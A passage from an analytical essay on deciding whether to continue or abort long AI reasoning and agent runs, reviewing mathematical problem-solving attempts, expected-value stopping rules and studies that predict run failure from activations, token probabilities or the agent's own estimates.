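Choosing the right problem may have mattered more than persistence in the August results. According to eWeek, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. TheZvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work.

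Anyone who repeats a solved problem has some hindsight, because they already know an AI can solve it and so avoid the many problems on which a run would fail. Nobody had that information for Bloom's list, where Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68 problems at $300 each, although they also had to write their proofs in Lean.

### Long runs with a person involved

In other accounts, a person keeps the model working and points out its mistakes. zhbchao summarises an interview with the mathematician Ernest Ryu, who spent 12 hours over three nights with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. Ryu guided the model throughout and reliably checked each attempt. Long unattended runs on open problems usually lack such a check, so it's hard to say how much the model's extra hours would have achieved without him.

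OpenAI's entry to First Proof, a set of ten research questions, also involved people. In *First Proof submissions*, the company describes manual interactions with its models and says that for some problems it used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts. It first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside experts analysed it. If experts need days to find the flaw in a proof, even a persistent model may mistake the proof for a correct one and stop.

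Some of the most impressive long runs involve many agents. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* describes how coordinated agents at OpenAI settled a ninety-year-old question about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the number of tokens used, since several agents can work at once. We also can't tell from the elapsed time whether the success came from the long search, the way the agents shared the work, or the model itself.

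Training makes it even harder to isolate the effect of a longer run. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how three OpenAI researchers set out to train a model to think for hours at a time. The model earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the project combined new training with longer thinking, the score can't show what extra hours would have done for an older model.

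A cleaner experiment would be expensive but feasible. Epoch AI has published the code for FrontierMath Erdős, so a tester could run one model on all 68 problems with a fixed setup and a hidden cap of $3,000 per problem. This would cost at most $204,000, about what Epoch AI spent on its less systematic attempts. The same runs would give the success rate at every smaller budget. The harness could also make a random half of the runs continue when the model tried to stop, as in the experiment proposed earlier with logical constraints. Comparing the two halves would show how many open problems the model had been leaving unsolved by giving up.

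## Telling a hopeless run from an unfinished one

A run that has failed for 5 million tokens may be close to a solution or may never reach one, and the operator has to guess which. If the operator could tell in advance which runs would succeed, proponents of all three views would agree to continue those runs and end the others at once.

### When to continue

The rule used earlier, V h₁(t) > c, covers only the next token and leaves out what that token could earn elsewhere. The full rational rule includes both longer stretches and other uses. Let P(n) be the chance that a run solves its problem within the next n tokens, given everything it has done so far. Let N(n) be the average number of tokens it would use in that stretch, since it may finish early. If a solution is worth V, a token costs c, and a token used elsewhere would earn a net value of a, the run should continue as long as some n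 satisfies

$$V\,P(n) > (c + a)\,N(n).$$

Trying more than one n is necessary because a run may need a lot of groundwork before it can succeed.

Suppose a solution is worth $500, tokens cost $10 per million, and another million tokens would give the run a 5% chance of success. Those tokens have an expected value of $25, which exceeds their $10 cost, so the run should continue. But if tokens are scarce and the same million would have a 10% chance of solving another $500 problem, it would have an expected value of $50 there, and the operator should switch.

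Tokens already used don't appear in the formula. If the run has cost $200 so far, that money is gone whatever the operator decides. The earlier tokens still matter, because a long failure suggests a low solving rate and the run may be able to build on the work they produced.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose a related rule, which stops a run when its chance of a correct final answer falls below the value of a fallback, such as asking a person. They prove that, with perfect knowledge of that chance, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing. But it can stop too soon when the run is about to reveal more about its chance of success. They call the benefit of continuing in such cases the "option value of waiting". Suppose the fallback is worth 0.25 of a correct answer, and a test will soon show either that the run has an 80% chance of success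 or that it has none. If the better result has a 25% probability, the run's current chance of success is 20%, so the rule stops it. Waiting for the test, and using the fallback only if the run has no chance, is worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.39, before accounting for the tokens the test uses.

Nobody knows the true chance of success, so Davidov and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate it from the model's internal activations. On olympiad problems, Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, normally got 16% right. When the rule withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were right. Out of 1,000 problems, the model would then give 64 right answers instead of 160. Withholding so many answers makes sense if a stronger model takes over the other 900 problems, but otherwise it loses 96 correct answers.

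### Asking the agent

An operator could also ask the agent whether it expects to succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* using recorded runs. They went through each run step by step, showed the model that produced it the history so far and the budget used, and asked how much more budget it needed. The model answered with a range or with "impossible". The run was already over, so the questions couldn't affect it.

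The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task. In Sokoban, the agent solves puzzles by pushing boxes. In Search-R1, it answers questions that need several searches, and in SWE-bench, it repairs software. In Warehouse, it runs a simulated supply business with limited money, time and storage.

The agents were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that would fail, they still called success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly changed their minds only in the last fifth. Some error is unavoidable, since the cost of one agent on one task can vary up to 30-fold between runs, according to Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*

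Lin and colleagues conclude that budget awareness is only weakly related to task skill, with a correlation of about 0.35, but they are inconsistent about which measure of awareness this figure describes. Recalculating the correlation from the 15 combinations with a published success rate gives about 0.45, whether awareness means judging feasibility correctly or giving a range that contains the budget actually needed. With so few combinations, even 0.45 could be due to chance.

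A simple policy is to end each run the first time the agent answers "impossible". Lin and colleagues report that this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Counting false aborts

A false abort ends a run that would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues report false-abort rates of 2.2% to 6.6%, but they counted checkpoints instead of runs. On Warehouse, GPT-5.2 has 176 false aborts but only 64 successful runs, so some runs must be counted several times. Its 13.8% rate there is 176 divided by 1,279 checkpoints, about ten for each of its 128 runs. Those checkpoints include ones from the 64 failed runs, which could not be falsely aborted.

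A single false alarm is enough to end a run, so the useful figure is the share of successful runs with at least one. With ten checkpoints per run, 176 false alarms must affect at least 18 of the 64 successful runs, or 28%, and could affect all of them. The reported loss of at most 4.2 points is therefore hard to rely on.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False alarms, all five models |
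|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 |

Warehouse accounts for the largest savings and nearly all the false alarms. Success there is also artificial, because Lin and colleagues set targets after each run so that half the runs would meet them. The SWE-bench result is more encouraging, but they checked at most 512 points per model, and one model's runs contained 3,715. An agent asked at every step would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

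In this study, "impossible" meant only that the agent couldn't finish within a stated budget, which on Sokoban was just 2,500 tokens. A run labeled impossible might have succeeded with more tokens. The models also ran with little or no thinking, so the results may not apply to agents that reason at length.

Training can improve these judgements, at least on a narrow task. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at judging feasibility on Sokoban from 26% to about 90%. Half the test cases were feasible, so guessing would have scored 50%, which suggests that much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. Trained estimators kept only 17% to 36% of their training reward when Lin and colleagues moved them to a different task.

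### Activations, token probabilities and text

Other methods predict failure without asking the agent. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the model's activations at each of the first six rounds of a task. A run had to pass each probe's check to continue. False aborts accumulate over repeated checks. If six independent checks each spare 98% of successful runs, only 89% survive all six. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the thresholds by the share of successful runs that survive the whole sequence, which is the right way to count false aborts.

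The classifier in *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, since very low ones suggest uncertainty. It also uses the length of each step and how much the step repeats the one before. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the task and the agent's recent steps, so it also works with closed models.

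| Study | Agents tested | Tasks | Saving | Successful runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | a crafting game and simulated shopping | 14% to 45% of all generated tokens | about 5% |
| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | web questions and SWE-bench | 15% to 20% of the energy wasted on failures | under 5% |
| *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash | SWE-bench | 15% to 20% of all tokens | about 5% |

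Probes on activations saved the most tokens, up to 60% if the operator accepts losing 10% of successful runs. With that loss limited to 5%, probes on Qwen3-1.7B saved 42% on the shopping task, while a classifier that used only visible behaviour and token probabilities saved 10%. But these results come from small models on short tasks, and outsiders can't read the activations of closed models. On mathematics, Oladri and colleagues' non-convergence probe did only slightly better than guessing.

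Token probabilities are a weaker signal. Pham and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 with the 30-billion-parameter models and did no better than chance with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. They counted the energy used by falsely aborted runs as waste, so stopping very early could increase total waste. On Qwen3.6-27B, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* found that an adapted version of AgentStop saved 12.5% of tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule that only counted steps and 20.4% for the text monitor.

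### A bad run or a hard problem

A predictor can score well just by recognising hard problems. Suppose a model nearly always solves one task and nearly always fails another. A predictor that distinguishes the two tasks will look accurate, even if it cannot tell which attempt at the same task is going well.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found that task difficulty accounts for most of the apparent success of text-based predictors on SWE-bench Verified. They used runs from seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of a run had an AUC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Once Shi and Assunção controlled for the task's difficulty and the model's general ability, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

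*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly on 147,002 recorded runs by three open models, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, its predictors ranked attempts at the same task no better than guessing (AUC 0.50), and they did about the same on tasks the agents solved less than 25% of the time. By 60,000 tokens the AUC had risen to 0.56 in the largest dataset, but only 23% of runs were still going.

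Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated stopping unpromising runs at 20,000 tokens and restarting them with the remaining budget. Letting every run continue solved more tasks for fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings. The budgets were only 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, so each restart gave up a large share of the budget. Still, a predictor that can't distinguish between attempts is a poor basis for choosing which ones to restart.

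These predictors look accurate because they pick up on the difficulty of the problem and which model is attempting it. If one model attempts a single hard problem 100 times, both are the same in every run, so neither helps tell a hopeless run from an unfinished one. A predictor that has learned to recognise hard problems might predict that all 100 runs will fail.

Activations may contain more information about the run itself, but Ruan and colleagues' main accuracy figures mix comparisons within and between tasks. Comparing the probe's scores for successful and failed attempts at the same task would show how much information about each run it captures.

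### Answers that look settled

A model that keeps giving the same answer can also look finished when it isn't. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted recorded reasoning at regular intervals, asked for an answer, and simulated stopping once recent answers agreed. On one problem, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the same answer, 37, ten times in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when it was left to finish.

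Researchers tested 3,520 versions of a rule for stopping a model early, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three sets of competition mathematics problems. No version met any of the three standards for accuracy and token savings that they had set in advance. In one version that saved 32% of tokens, about one stop in nine locked in an answer that the model would have abandoned if it had continued. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a wrong answer, and 16 kept it from losing a right one.

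A model has to say something when asked, even if it hasn't worked out the answer. Early in the reasoning, the model gave different answers to two wordings of the question 54% of the time. A rule called DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, saved 28% of tokens and lost 0.5 points of accuracy. The best agreement rule lost 6 points for the same saving.

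Many harnesses, including the one McFadyen and colleagues used, end a run when the agent repeats itself. The findings of Mo and colleagues don't transfer directly, because a submission the agent chose to make is better evidence than an answer it had to give halfway through. But the findings suggest that repetition alone is a poor reason to call a run hopeless.

Even a good stopping rule may not work on a new kind of task. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tuned stopping rules for four open models so that at most 5% of all questions would be lost. A question counts as lost if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but not with shortened reasoning. When they used the rules on a different benchmark, the loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 cases. The learned rules also saved only slightly more tokens on average than a fixed token limit (22.7% compared with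 20.5%).

Dong and colleagues studied only when to accept an answer. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a rule for giving up, which ends the reasoning if the model's confidence doesn't rise on schedule. The paper reports results only for mathematics and science questions. On a research problem where the key idea comes late, confidence might stay low until just before the solution.

### What a false abort costs

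A stopping rule can lose some successful runs and still be worth using. Suppose that 100 runs use 1 million tokens each and ten succeed. Each success costs 10 million tokens. Now add a rule that halves the cost of every failed run but also ends one of the ten successful runs halfway:

$$\frac{90 \times 0.5 + 9 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{9} = \frac{54.5}{9} \approx 6.1 \text{ million tokens per success.}$$

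The number of tokens used per success falls by about 40%. Aborting early is clearly worthwhile for someone with thousands of similar problems, because using the saved tokens on other problems will produce more solutions than are lost by stopping runs that would have succeeded.

On a single very hard problem, only one run in the original 100 may have been going to succeed. If the rule ends that run, the operator saves about half the tokens but gets no solution. The operator can use the saved tokens for more attempts, but whether that makes up for the loss depends on how often the rule ends runs that would have succeeded on that problem.

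The next table assumes a problem that each full run solves 1% of the time, with 100 million tokens available. The rule again halves the number of tokens a failed run uses, but it also stops some runs halfway that would have succeeded.

| Rule | Number of runs | Chance of at least one solution |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 100 | 63% |
| Ends 10% of successful runs, saved tokens unused | 100 | 60% |
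| Ends 10% of successful runs, saved tokens pay for new runs | 198 | 83% |
| Ends 60% of successful runs, saved tokens pay for new runs | 199 | 55% |
| Ends every successful run, saved tokens pay for new runs | 200 | 0% |

With these numbers, the rule helps if the operator reuses the saved tokens and the rule ends fewer than about half of the successful runs. A rule tested on easier problems may end only 5% or 10% of the successful runs on those problems but far more on very hard ones, where a successful run can look like a failure most of the way through. One of Astra's solutions on FrontierMath Erdős cost $1,384, while others cost less than $100. A rule fitted to the cheaper solutions might have ended the expensive run long before it succeeded.

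Simple rules can have the same bad luck, as Zhang and colleagues' cut-off did when it ended searches just before the tool recovered.

### Frontier models on very hard problems

None of these studies tests a frontier model, reasoning at length, on problems that it solves perhaps once in 100 runs. Two come closest, in different ways. Shi and Assunção included strong Claude models, but on a benchmark where the best model solves 77% of the tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues looked separately at tasks with low success rates, but used open models and runs that mostly ended within 60,000 tokens. We can't tell from these studies whether a run of 10 million tokens would show clearer signs of failure after 5 million.

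Rare successes also make a rule hard to check. Ruan and colleagues calculate how many successful runs a tester needs to be 95% confident that a rule keeps at least a share ρ of them. Even if the rule loses none in the test, the number is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \rho}.$$

Supporting a promise to keep 98% of successful runs takes 149 successes, and supporting a promise to keep 99% takes 299. If one run in 100 succeeds, collecting 299 successes takes about 29,900 runs, which would cost roughly $9 million at $300 each. Astra's 14 successful attempts on FrontierMath Erdős could support a promise of 81% at most, and they cover only five problems.

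A laboratory that has already recorded its runs could do the check with much less computation, because it can replay any stopping rule on them without running the model again. OpenAI's October 2026 release includes about 234 full solutions, enough in principle to test for a loss of little more than 1%. But most of those problems apparently had only one run, and testing whether a rule distinguishes a bad run from a hard problem also requires repeated attempts at the same problem, including both successes and failures.
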